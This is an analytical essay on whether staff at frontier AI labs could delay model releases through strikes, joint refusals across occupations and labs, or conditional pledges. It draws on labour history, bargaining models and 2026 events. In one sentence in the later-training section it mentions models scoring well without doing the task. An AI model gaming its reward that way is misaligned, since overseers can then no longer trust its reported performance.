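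Writers are hard to replace on a good series, but a studio with finished scripts can keep filming for some time. The writers' pickets shut down some productions early on because drivers and crew members wouldn't cross them. Once the actors also went on strike, most scripted production in the United States stopped. Even then, the whole industry wasn't acting together, because the directors' union had settled in June without a strike and the crew unions were still under contract.

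The writers ended their strike on 27 September and the actors on 9 November. The writers' contract stopped studios from reducing a writer's credit and pay by counting AI-generated text as source material. It also barred studios from requiring writers to use AI, and it made them disclose when material they gave writers was AI-generated. The actors won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of themselves. Both contracts left the studios free to keep using AI. Their terms are closer to the safeguards that lab staff might ask for than to a veto on releasing a model.

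The writers' negotiations broke down in May and resumed in August, a few weeks after the actors also went on strike. This timing is only weak evidence that the second strike helped, because by then the studios were also running short of scripts and the strikers were low on money.

The stronger lesson from Hollywood is that employers can concede more easily when their competitors concede too. A studio that accepted limits on AI in 2023 had less reason to fear being undercut, because it knew its main rivals were accepting them in the same contract. The studios' joint organisation let them share the burden of conceding, just as the railroads' organisation had helped them share the costs of beating a strike in 1894. Frontier labs have no equivalent body that bargains with their staff.

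### Refusing to build: the green bans

All these unions were mainly concerned with the terms of their own work. The Builders Labourers Federation in New South Wales refused work because of what developers wanted to build, so it is a closer parallel to staff who object to a model.

The union represented demolition workers, scaffolders, riggers and other labourers, and Jack Mundey, a communist, led it in 1971. Thirteen women from the Sydney suburb of Hunters Hill asked it to help save Kelly's Bush, a patch of bushland where the developer A.V. Jennings planned to build housing. The union asked them to call a public meeting first, to show that residents wanted its help. Several hundred people came, and the union announced that its members would not work on the site.

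Jennings threatened to use non-union labour. Builders' labourers on a half-finished Jennings office block in North Sydney replied that they would never finish it if the company touched Kelly's Bush. Jennings gave up the housing plan.

By the mid-1970s the union had imposed more than forty of these "green bans", holding up development usually valued at about A$3 billion. The bans protected parkland, historic buildings and working-class housing, including much of the Rocks, Sydney's oldest district. The crane and bulldozer drivers' union supported some of them, but the main union of skilled building workers, such as carpenters, often criticised them.

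Most builders' labourers had skills that an employer could replace fairly easily, so scarce talent doesn't explain their success, but they had other advantages. Demolition and site clearing come first, so a developer couldn't start without them. The union was well organised across central Sydney, so a developer who hired another builder usually met the same ban. During the building boom, members could refuse one site and earn their wages on another, so a ban could last for years without a strike fund.

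The residents also gave the bans a legitimacy that a union acting on its own opinion would have lacked. Mundey's members were backing local people who had usually gone to the council and the state government first, rather than claiming a general right to decide what Sydney should look like.

The green bans were mostly vetoes, at least of the plans as they stood, but a developer could often bear the loss of one blocked site. It paid interest on the money tied up there, but it could build elsewhere. A frontier lab whose staff blocked its main model would have far fewer alternatives, so the green bans are encouraging evidence for refusals on public grounds but much less encouraging for stopping a flagship release.

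A fight inside the union ended the bans. In 1974 the federation's national leadership, under Norm Gallagher, set up a rival branch in New South Wales, and employers helped by hiring only the new branch's members. A building slump had already made jobs harder to find. The Sydney leaders gave in by March 1975. Gallagher's branch expelled Mundey and others, and dropped many of the bans.

Some of the results lasted. Kelly's Bush is still a public park, and later in the decade New South Wales passed heritage and planning laws that gave residents more say. But the way the bans ended counts against the idea that a bigger union will be firmer. A wider union has officials and members who may not share a local branch's convictions, and an employer can look for allies among them.

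### Counting ordinary strikes

Famous strikes are a poor guide to typical ones, and the best counts of ordinary American strikes come from the same period as Pullman. The federal Commissioner of Labor (1907) recorded 36,757 strikes of at least a day between 1881 and 1905. Overall, strikes failed completely in 37% of the establishments involved, compared with 77% for sympathy strikes.

Pullman accounts for some of the sympathy strike failures, but not most. A quarter of the establishments with sympathy strikes had them in 1894. Even if all of those strikes failed, sympathy strikes in other years still failed in about 69% of establishments.

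This is a serious warning about sympathy strikes, but it doesn't show that they make things worse. Unions are more likely to call for outside help when the original strike is going badly, and the figures can't show how the original strikers would have done without that help. Strikes over whom employers employed failed nearly as often as sympathy strikes, in 74% of establishments, compared with 31% for strikes over wage increases alone. Employers may have been resisting challenges to their control of the business, whether or not the strikers had a dispute of their own. If so, lab staff could face similar resistance, because a demand about releasing a model also challenges management's control. However, strikes over union recognition and union rules failed in only 43% of establishments, a lower rate than this explanation would suggest.

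Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022), in *Pitting the Working Class against Itself*, used government records of 4,528 strikes from 1881 to 1886 to separate some of these influences. They estimated how each feature of a strike changed the strikers' chance of winning at least part of their demands, after allowing for factors such as the strike's length, cause and industry. Hiring replacements cut that chance by about 33 percentage points, the largest effect they found. Union backing raised it by about 14 points. Strikes that spread to several firms in the same industry and area also did better, which is some evidence that action across employers helps.

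They conclude that solidarity within the struck firm is necessary for success but not sufficient. Their numbers strongly support "not sufficient", since 42% of strikes joined by the entire workforce still failed. But "necessary" is too strong, because strikes joined by half the workforce or less still won 18% of the time.

These figures also reflect the state's role. Replacement workers cut a strike's chance of success by 35 percentage points in New York, where police attacked pickets and escorted strikebreakers, but by only 21 points in Chicago, where the mayor kept the police from doing so.

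This evidence has limits. Employers presumably hired replacements where they expected that to succeed, so some of the 33 points may reflect strikes that were already weak. The records show how much of the workforce struck but not how many occupations took part, and Isaac and colleagues grouped sympathy strikes with disputes over recognition and work rules instead of estimating their effect separately. The strikers were also mostly manual workers in the 1880s. Newer evidence is thin. *Striking Outcomes* (2025), a conference abstract for a dissertation on what makes strikes effective, describes outcomes since 2008 as understudied.

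### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Joint action by several trades is not sufficient, as the shopmen found in 1922. It doesn't seem to be strictly necessary either, because the builders' labourers stopped projects that other building unions would have worked on. Although scaffolders and demolition workers could be counted as different trades, they belonged to one union of labourers rather than an alliance across the building industry.

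The cases better support a conditional claim, that adding an occupation helps when its members could otherwise keep the work going, as firemen could by replacing engineers and pilots did by flying during the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike. It helps less when the employer can wait, or when the company losing money can't grant the demand. A government determined to break the strike can outweigh all of these factors.

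Even that claim rests on a handful of cases that differ in almost every respect and are famous partly because they ended dramatically. Historians rarely record a threat that wins a small concession in private or a refusal that collapses within hours. We can use the cases to find exceptions to a rule, but not to estimate how often joint action works.

| Case | How replaceable the workers were | Who joined | What the state did | Result |
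|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway brotherhoods, 1916 | Hard to replace once all four crafts threatened to leave | Four craft unions across the major railroads, without shop or track workers | Congress imposed the eight-hour day | Won without a strike |
| Railway shopmen, 1922 | Replaceable over several weeks, since repairs could wait | Seven unions, without the train crews | The labour board took away seniority and a court banned most strike activity | Mostly lost, with some separate settlements |
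| Air traffic controllers, 1981 | Slow to replace, but a reduced service needed fewer of them | One occupation, with brief support from Canada | The government was the employer and dismissed the strikers | Lost, and the union lost its bargaining rights |
| Hollywood writers and actors, 2023 | Writers replaceable for a while by finished scripts, actors much less so | Two unions with separate disputes, against the main studios together | Largely stayed out | Won limits on AI, among other terms |
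| New South Wales green bans, 1971–75 | Fairly easy to replace by skill, but hard in a boom with strong union control of sites | One labourers' union, sometimes with crane and bulldozer drivers | Opposed many bans, then passed heritage and planning laws | Stopped or changed many projects until the national union took over the branch |

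## Which jobs a release depends on, and when acting together adds power

In 1916 a railroad could have promoted its firemen to replace striking engineers, so both crafts gained by threatening to leave together. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, built a general model of this situation with a firm and two groups of workers. The groups first decide whether to organise jointly or separately, and the firm then bargains with whatever unions they form.

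Two groups of workers are substitutes if the firm can get most of its output from either one alone, and complements if it needs both to produce much. Horn and Wolinsky's main result is that groups that are substitutes form a joint union, while groups that are complements form separate ones.

### Two trades and an output of 100

Suppose a firm employs two trades and its full output is worth 100. It produces nothing if neither trade is working. When the firm negotiates with either trade's union, both sides assume that the other trade will be working, and they split equally whatever value their agreement adds.

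If one trade alone yields 20 and both together yield 100, an agreement with the second trade adds 80, and that trade gets half, or 40. The same reasoning gives the other trade 40, and the firm keeps 20. If the trades merged, a single agreement would add 100, and the joint union would get 50 for everyone. The trades do better apart because each can threaten to take away 80. These threats overlap, so they total 160, whereas a joint union can threaten to take away only 100.

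If the firm can earn 80 with only one trade, an agreement with the second adds only 20. Separate unions then get 10 each, and the firm keeps 80. A joint union still gets 50, so merging raises the workers' total from 20 to 50, because the firm can no longer resist one trade's demands by relying on the other.

In general, if one trade alone yields *y*, separate unions get 100 − *y* between them and a joint union gets 50. The unions therefore get more by merging when *y* is above 50.

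The employer would prefer the opposite arrangement. With complements, the firm keeps 20 if the trades bargain separately and 50 if they merge, so it should welcome one big union. With substitutes, it keeps 80 if they bargain separately, and it would pay a good deal to keep them apart. Horn and Wolinsky also consider how a firm might try to influence how its workers organise. The railroads Debs described, which cut wages one group at a time, had a clear interest in exerting that influence.

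This result is a problem for anyone who wants every AI worker in one union. A group that the lab can't do without gets more by bargaining alone, at least over pay, so researchers who think they are irreplaceable would have no financial reason to share a union with data-centre technicians. They could be wrong about being irreplaceable. Locomotive engineers stayed out of Debs's federation even though the Burlington railroad had recently replaced its engineers.

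### From pay to a yes-or-no decision

Unlike a wage, which can rise by any amount, the decision to release a model this month is yes or no. Once resisting staff would hurt the lab more than delaying the release, extra pressure gains them nothing more.

Suppose a delay would cost the lab 50, and management is certain that staff will carry out their threat. If the trades are complements, a refusal by either one would cost the lab 80, so one trade can win the delay alone. If they are substitutes, a refusal by one would cost only 20, and the lab would accept that loss rather than delay. A joint refusal would cost 100 and win the delay. Adding the second trade therefore changes the outcome only when its members could otherwise have kept most of the work going.

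Management is rarely that certain. Suppose it thinks each trade has a 60% chance of going through with a refusal, independently of the other. The chance that both refuse is then 36%, and the chance that only one does is 48%. For complements, the expected cost to the lab is about 74 (36% of 100 plus 48% of 80). For substitutes it is about 46, too little to win the delay. If both trades belong to one union with the same 60% chance of bringing everyone out, the expected cost is 60 in either case. Merging therefore gives substitutes more leverage and complements less, as it does over pay.

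These calculations leave out a lot. They count the cost of a refusal all at once, but a real refusal costs the lab a little each day, so management can wait to see whether it lasts. The railroads did this during the 1922 shopmen's strike.

Management can also pay staff to break the refusal. A lab that would lose 50 from a delay should be willing to pay up to 50 in bonuses to people who agree to keep working. Those bonuses would be a defeat for a union trying to stop a release, even though a union bargaining over pay would count them as a victory.

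Staff who want the launch postponed also benefit from a delay whether or not they refuse to work, so each trade may leave the risk of refusing to the other. Some of their colleagues will want the launch to go ahead and may volunteer to do the refusers' work. Besides launching fully or delaying, management can release the model to a few customers first or add a safeguard, and hope that the refusal loses support.

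Timing is the hardest thing to capture in a single number. A lab may be unable to manage without its researchers in March but hardly need them in September, because the work has moved to another stage.

### The jobs behind a release

The table gives rough timings for a refusal by most of the people in each group.

| Stage | Who does the work | Likeliest replacements | When a refusal would start to hurt |
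|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Researchers, data engineers, engineers who keep the chips running | Colleagues from other teams, AI agents, suppliers' engineers | At once before the run starts, after days or weeks once it is going |
| Later training | Researchers, writers of training tasks, contract workers who rate answers | Other contractors, ratings by AI models | Days to weeks |
| Safety testing | Evaluation staff, security and biology specialists, outside testers | Automated tests, other outside testers, or nobody | At once if the lab won't launch without results, otherwise perhaps never |
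| Serving | Engineers who make the model run cheaply, data-centre technicians | Cloud companies' staff, using the previous model's software | Days to weeks |
| Launch | A few engineers with access, plus product, legal and press staff | Managers | Within hours, but only if nearly everyone with access refuses |
| Maintenance | On-call engineers, staff who monitor abuse, customer support | Automated recovery, managers, contractors | Anything from hours to months |

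Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses many thousands of chips to teach a model to predict text and other data. The lab depends on people most before this stage begins, when researchers run small experiments to choose the model's design and data. A mistake at that point can waste months of computing. Few people have done this work at the largest scale, so each week they refused to do it would probably delay the run by a week.

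Once the training run is going, software does most of the routine work. Meta reported at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures during two months of training OPT-175B, a model it released in 2022, on 992 chips. According to its 2024 report on Llama 3, that run stopped unexpectedly 419 times during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, but staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The two sets of figures don't cover quite the same thing, and runs have grown since. Still, a walkout in the middle of the Llama 3 run might have had no effect for two weeks.

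Later training turns the result into a product. Staff and contractors write practice tasks, people or other models rate the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the better ones. Researchers have to decide what to reward and notice when a model is scoring well without doing the task. Raters are easier to replace than these researchers. Labs buy much of this work from outside suppliers, and in its 2022 research on constitutional AI, Anthropic used a model's own ratings in place of human ones when training against harmful answers.

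If the researchers walked out at this stage, the lab could release an earlier saved version of the model. That version would be less capable, and it might also be less safe, because developers use later training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

If a lab's rules treat a missing safety test as a reason to wait, a few dozen testers can hold up a launch that thousands of people have worked on. But the lab's leaders write those rules and can change them. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. If management will release a model anyway, refusing to test it leaves the public with the same model and less knowledge of what it can do.

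Testers would probably do better to run the tests and decline to endorse the release than to not run them at all. The test results would then exist, but management still wouldn't have a clean report. Outside assessors could contradict the testers, but they would be working from the testers' own results.

To serve a model, meaning to run it for customers, engineers compress it, divide it among chips and work out how much computing the launch will need. They can reuse most of the same software if the model is built much like its predecessor, but a new design needs more work. Much of the hardware belongs to cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell some labs' models to their own customers. The cloud companies' engineers could take over part of the job, so the outcome of a dispute at one lab can depend on what workers at another company do.

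The decisive technical step on launch day is changing a setting so that customers' requests go to the new model. Labs usually give several people permission to do this, so that one absence can't block an urgent fix, and some of those people are managers. Lawyers and press officers prepare the announcement, but a lab in a hurry could manage with a short blog post.

Maintenance takes more people, though a service can run for a long time with far fewer than it normally employs. Elon Musk told the BBC that he cut Twitter's staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months of buying it in October 2022. The site had more outages but kept running. Musk still had about 1,500 willing workers, and a frontier model is probably harder to keep running than a social network. But a lab's managers would only need to keep the service running until the staff who refused to work gave up.

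The most useful allies therefore change as the work proceeds. Before pretraining, researchers need the support of other research teams who could cover for them. By launch day, they need the support of the serving engineers, the cloud companies' staff and the managers with access. Office cleaners and recruiters wouldn't help much at either point, because they couldn't keep the work going if the researchers stopped, and it could continue without them for some time.

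### Why a finished model needs so few people

A railway can't store journeys, so every train needs a crew on the day it runs, no matter how much work crews did the year before. That is why the ARU could halt traffic within days, and why 2,500 strikebreakers weren't enough to restore normal service.

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Hundreds of people may have spent a year producing it, but once it is finished, the lab already has the benefit of their work. Copying the file takes little time or money, and serving twice as many customers takes more chips but hardly any more staff. A lab might need only a few dozen people to put a finished model on sale.

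Staff may therefore learn about a danger just as they lose the power to do much about it. The strongest evidence about what a model can do comes during testing, when pretraining is over and the lab needs its researchers least. Refusing to work before pretraining would disrupt the lab more, but staff would then be objecting to a model that doesn't exist yet, based on forecasts their colleagues may not share.

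They could avoid this problem by agreeing on conditions before a training run begins. Staff might announce that they will stop work if the finished model passes a named danger threshold and the lab releases it without certain safeguards. Management would then know about the possible stoppage before spending money on the run. But management still has to believe the threat months later, when some of the people who made it may have left.

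Researchers could instead stop work on the next model. Suppose the invented lab from earlier, whose new model earns $50 million a week, is building a successor that would earn $80 million a week. If researchers hold up the successor for eight weeks, the lab loses $30 million a week, or $240 million in all. That is more than the $200 million cost of the four-week delay they want, so management should agree to the delay if it is certain they would stop work. If it sees only a 30% chance of that, the expected cost is $72 million, and the researchers would have to threaten to stop work for more than 22 weeks to make agreeing the less expensive choice.

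Some DeepMind staff in London have considered something similar. Lovely quotes *The Guardian*'s account of "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work likely to significantly improve core products such as Google's Gemini models, but keep making smaller updates so that management couldn't tell who was taking part. Their demands include an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

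Quietly holding back effort suits research work because a manager can't easily see that a researcher has stopped contributing good ideas, whereas an engineer leaving a locomotive is obvious. This secrecy protects the participants and makes them hard to replace, but it also makes the threat hard to believe. A slow month for Gemini would look much the same with or without a strike, so neither management nor the union can count the participants, and a wavering researcher can't know whether anyone else is holding back.

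### How far AI could replace the refusers

A frontier lab already runs software that does some of its employees' work, and if they strike, it can start more copies the same day. Employers in earlier strikes had to find strikebreakers and bring them to the site.

According to *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge research ideas, frontier labs report that agents now write much of their code and support a fast-growing number of experiments. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks their abilities by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that the best models' horizon was about an hour and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The best models of late 2026 have horizons well over an hour.

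An AI that succeeds at a task only half the time could still replace a worker where a computer can check the answer, because the lab can run the task again when it fails. This probably makes software and infrastructure engineers the easiest technical staff to replace with AI, and they do much of the work in the last weeks before a launch.

Researchers' main remaining advantage over AI is supposed to be taste, their judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. To test part of this, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research tasks for *TasteVal* (2026), on subjects such as choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts. AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out everyone's instructions. The experts had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google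 DeepMind and Nvidia, so they were similar to the people a lab would need to replace.

The benchmark scores a model by how efficiently its experiments use computing, compared with the experts' experiments. A lab in a dispute with its staff would care about much the same ratio, but it wouldn't need a model to be as efficient as its researchers. If a model's choices wasted half the computing, the lab could still make progress for a few weeks by moving chips from other projects.

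*TasteVal* gave everyone a problem to solve, though, and a lab whose researchers have left also has to choose its problems. *rTaste* studied a less structured stage of research, in which agents read a recent paper, proposed five cheap experiments and predicted the outcomes. It then compared those predictions with the results. The agents were relatively weak at judging their own proposals. *rTaste* also cites a METR risk assessment of agents inside four frontier labs, which found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

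That may not protect the researchers much. Senior managers already set agendas and budgets, and in a dispute they could keep doing so while agents handled the experiments and the code. Railroads did something similar in 1894, when yardmasters coupled cars themselves. A lab would get less done this way and might make expensive mistakes, but a launch a few weeks away needs little new research.

The lab might even use the disputed model to do the jobs of staff who refuse to help release it. The model's safety would then matter before release, because the people who normally check its work would not be working.

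AI agents also change when joint action adds leverage. In the earlier example of two complementary trades, the lab lost 80 if either refused. If agents fill the gaps so that one trade alone yields 80 instead of 20, the lab loses only 20 from a single refusal, which is no longer enough to win a delay that would lose it 50. If agents working without either trade yield 30, the lab loses 70 from a joint refusal, which is still enough. Once agents alone yield more than 50, even a joint refusal fails.

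Lovely describes a future in which staff lose their leverage once AI can do AI research. The example suggests a slightly different one, in which each occupation loses its separate power before then but joint refusal keeps working for a while longer. The case for acting across occupations could therefore get stronger over the next year or two even as staff power as a whole declines.

Automation may first make some people harder to replace. If ten engineers and a thousand agents do what two hundred engineers used to do, those ten know how the system fits together, and losing them could set the lab back badly. Lovely's conclusion would then be some years too early. But ten people are easier to pay off than two hundred, and METR's trend gives little reason to expect such a period to last. On balance, Lovely seems right that staff who want to use their power should not wait.

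### The security guards' strike

Supporters of an industry-wide union would also enrol support workers, whose power researchers and engineers rarely discuss. A dispute involving security guards in 2026 was an unplanned test of that power. The Service Employees International Union's western branch for building-service workers represents about 14,000 guards in California, including some at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The dispute was with the contractors that employ the guards, such as Allied Universal and Securitas. According to Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026), a page from the guards' campaign, the contractors first offered a rise of 25 cents spread over four years.

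The dispute affected Anthropic before anyone had gone on strike. In late August, Allied Universal warned the company that guards might walk out, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home on a Monday and Tuesday. The union said it had neither authorised nor threatened a strike that week, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (2026). Anthropic generally asked employees to be in the office only 25% of the time anyway.

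The union authorised a strike on 2 September and gave 72 hours' notice on the 15th. The next day, no Bay Area technology company had yet announced that it would close an office, according to *美国科技巨头“看门人”要罢工，办公室可能被迫关闭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's report relaying *Business Insider*. Allied Universal said it would keep operating.

On 18 September thousands of security guards across California walked out. *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026), a report by San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED, says they wanted a path to a $30 minimum wage and better benefits from 15 contractors and employers. It is unclear what they won.

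The guards were asking for money, so their strike can't show how a lab would respond to a demand about a release, but it does give some idea of how much disruption guards can cause. Anthropic evidently didn't want its offices open without them. Maxwell mentions reports of threats against staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes that caution understandable. But the company hardly needed the offices for those two days, because its employees could write code and run experiments from home.

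Security guards are also fairly easy to replace. California requires only 32 hours of training within six months of registration, according to KQED's *Northern California Security Officers Campaign for Better Wages, Training* (2026). A contractor would struggle to replace thousands of guards at once, but a single lab could probably find enough for one building. A much longer strike might do more damage, especially where staff handle secret material they can't take home.

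Unlike the labs' researchers, the guards have a single union with members at several frontier labs' offices. They can act together across employers but don't have much power over a release. Researchers have more power, but almost no organisation. Joining the two groups wouldn't automatically combine these advantages, because leaving the offices unguarded would add little to a strike by researchers. American rules also discourage guards from sharing a union with other staff.

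Data-centre technicians look like stronger allies, because nobody can replace a failed chip remotely, but their refusal would take time to have an effect. Llama 3's training run used 16,384 chips, in about 2,048 servers of eight, and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If each interruption had permanently disabled a server, the cluster would have lost about a fifth of its servers in that time. The actual loss would have been smaller, because many of the faults needed no new hardware. A serious power or cooling failure could do far more damage within hours, but technicians can't plan a refusal around one.

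## Refusing at one lab and refusing at all of them

Staff who act at only one lab have to threaten more damage to win a delay, because an employer that delays alone may also lose customers to its rivals.

Suppose labs A and B are equally strong and plan to launch similar models in the same week. If both wait four weeks, each loses 5 in postponed sales. If only A waits, it also loses 25 from customers who move to B, for a total loss of 30, and B gains 25.

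A union at A alone needs a refusal that would make the lab lose more than 30. If management sees a 50% chance that staff will carry it out, the loss has to be more than 60. A union covering both labs could ask them to wait together. Each would then lose only 5 by waiting, and at the same odds a refusal that made each lab lose just over 10 would be enough.

The earlier example of a four-week delay left out A's incentive to launch on time once B has agreed to wait. A would then win 25 from B instead of losing 5. The difference is again 30, so the union would need as large a threat at A as if B were not waiting at all. The union can avoid this by making the deal conditional, so that neither lab has to wait until both have agreed, and staff stop work at any lab that refuses. A's managers then have to choose between losing 5 from a joint delay and losing more by refusing.

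A could still break the deal later. But if B had its model ready and could launch two days after A, A would gain only about 2 from its head start. It would also save 5 by not waiting, so breaking the deal would be worth about 7 to A, and a refusal that was certain to cause it a loss of 10 would deter it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as stuck in a situation where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced. The example fits that description if each lab's leaders would give up more than 5, but less than 30, for the added safety of a joint delay. It doesn't fit on money alone, because both labs earn more if both launch on time. Some executives talk as if they would make that trade. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in July that pacing development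 was "in everyone's interest". If he meant it, staff would mainly need to convince him that his rivals would wait too, rather than force a joint delay on him. A union with members at each lab might be able to do that, while competition law limits how far the companies can arrange a joint delay themselves.

The labs' written rules already depend on what rivals do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic's early safety policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, citing "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. In 2025 OpenAI reserved a narrower right to adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable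 safeguards. OpenAI has to announce any such change and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

A company that refuses alone can also face government action, on top of losing customers. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified systems for "any lawful purpose". Google could tell protesting staff that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was the only lab to refuse, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic's management made that decision, not its staff, but a lab that refused because of pressure from its employees would face the same risk.

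### Unions that bargain across competing firms

Economists have studied a similar problem with wages. Davidson (1988), in *Multiunit Bargaining in Oligopolistic Industries*, modelled an industry with a few competing firms and compared a separate union at each firm with one national union. The national union won higher wages. When one firm alone pays more, it tends to lose sales to its rivals, and jobs follow. A union at that firm represents only the workers who could lose their jobs, while a national union also represents the people the rivals hire.

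Dowrick (1989), in *Union-Oligopoly Bargaining*, found that unions can raise wages only if firms face weak competition or the unions act across the industry. If customers can easily switch, a union at one firm has very little to bargain over. Unions often say they aim to take labour out of competition, meaning that no employer can undercut another by paying less. Creane and Davidson, in *The Trade-Offs from Pattern Bargaining with Uncertain Production Costs*, note that this aim doesn't explain why firms agree to such terms. The employers in the two-lab example do have a reason, as the Hollywood studios did in 2023, because an employer loses less by conceding alongside a rival than by conceding alone.

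Davidson also concluded that industry-wide unions are stable, because the union at one firm gains nothing by cheating on the others. This is less reassuring for an agreement to delay a release than for one on wages, because anyone can check a wage on a payslip, but a lab can get around a delay by calling a new model an update or giving it to selected customers first. Staff who own shares in their lab may also profit if it launches while a rival is waiting. Davidson's result covers only cheating by unions, so a lab's management could still break the agreement.

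### Researchers at every lab, or everyone at one

The saving from a joint delay doesn't depend on which jobs the union's members do. A craft union of researchers with members at both labs would reduce the cost of waiting from 30 to 5, as an industrial union would. Adding engineers and technicians makes a refusal more damaging, but it doesn't stop customers from moving to a rival.

Suppose a refusal by researchers would cost each lab 12, and a refusal by all its staff would cost 25. Suppose also that the staff of a third lab, C, are outside the union. If C is as strong as A and B, a lab that delays alone loses 25 in customers, half to each rival. If A and B delay together, each still loses 12.5 to C and 5 in postponed sales, for a total of 17.5. C may gain more than this, because customers who would have moved between A and B can now go only to C. If C has enough chips to serve them all, the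 delay costs each lab 30, the same as delaying alone, so acting together saves nothing. A much weaker C might take only 3 from each lab.

The table assumes that the union makes the deal conditional on both labs agreeing, and that managers are certain staff will carry out their threat.

| Who delays | Cost to each lab that delays | Researchers refuse (12) | All staff refuse (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
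| One lab alone | 30 | Not enough | Not enough |
| A and B, with no third lab | 5 | Enough | Enough |
| A and B, with a weak third lab | 8 | Enough | Enough |
| A and B, with an equal third lab | 17.5 to 30 | Not enough | Enough if the cost stays below 25 |

In this example, researchers at both labs can win a delay that the entire staff of one lab can't. Wider membership makes a difference only when there is a strong outsider, and only up to a point. These results depend on the figures used. If a lab lost 35 from a full walkout, for example, its staff could win alone. But a union that can recruit only a limited number of people should probably recruit researchers at a second lab before it approaches every occupation at the first.

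### Pledges that bind only when enough people sign

A researcher who stops work alone risks dismissal and achieves almost nothing, so each person has a reason to wait for the others. Under a conditional pledge, nobody has to stop work until enough people have promised to, so people can sign without first trusting anyone else to act.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, describes such a pledge for lab staff. Signers would promise to spend at least K months away from work that advances AI models if at least N employees from each frontier lab signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal does not set N or K. Its provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

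If a pledge takes effect only when N people have signed at every lab, nobody has to stop while a rival carries on, but the lab with the least willing staff can block everyone else. If each lab has a 70% chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance that all seven do is only 8%, and for three labs it is 34%. The real chances would be higher, because news that alarms staff at one lab will alarm staff elsewhere. Still, a pledge that depends on Alibaba and DeepSeek may never take effect, since their researchers could face consequences well beyond losing a job.

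A low N is easy to reach but may not hurt the labs, while a high one may never be reached. Headcount is also a poor measure of disruption. A hundred signers could include most of the people who design a lab's next training run, or they could be mainly recruiters and sales staff. Setting a threshold for particular jobs would be better, though organisers would then need to know who does what inside each lab.

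Organisers also have to check that signers work where they say they do. Otherwise a manager who wanted to see the names could use false signatures to push the count over the threshold. Under the proposal, signers would give their real names and prove their employment, and a website would publish only the running total for each lab, with letters in place of the labs' names. The signers' names would be published once every lab had reached N. The proposal has no way to check a work email address without the risk of alerting the employer. A rising count would encourage people who are hesitating, but managers would see it too, and could offer bonuses or start looking for the organisers.

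Although the pledge removes the risk of signing alone, a signer could still end up stopping work alone. When the count passes N, each signer still has to believe that the others will stop. By then some will have changed their minds or moved to another lab, so the proposal would let people withdraw. Keeping the promise could be very hard on workers with H-1B visas, who have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Publishing the names would at least let colleagues see who hadn't joined the stoppage. Organisers could also begin with a one-day stoppage to see how many signers were serious before anyone gave up months of work.

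The proposal aims at a general slowdown rather than a particular release. Staff could add a similar condition to a threat over one model's safeguards, saying they would stop work only if enough people at the main rivals had made the same promise. Managers at each lab would then have some assurance that their competitors were under the same pressure.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* shows

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of competing labs acted together, but only to sign a statement. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It gives the same reason as the two-lab example, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

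Senior people at rival companies signed the statement, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list from 28 July, the day the statement came out, with 1,134 signatures. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces another count from that evening, which compared the signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn.

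| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Share of employer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The last column is rough. LinkedIn headcounts are imprecise, and the Google figure is probably a little high because the signatories come from all of Google but the headcount covers only DeepMind. The list kept growing, and Willison gives a total of 1,324 in early August.

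The statement is weak evidence that AI staff would stop work. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that it doesn't ask anyone to pause or slow down now, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. According to Axios, OpenAI also helped shape the wording. Staff at those two companies supplied about three-quarters of the signatures. They were publicly agreeing with their employers, and they gave up no pay and made no demand of management.

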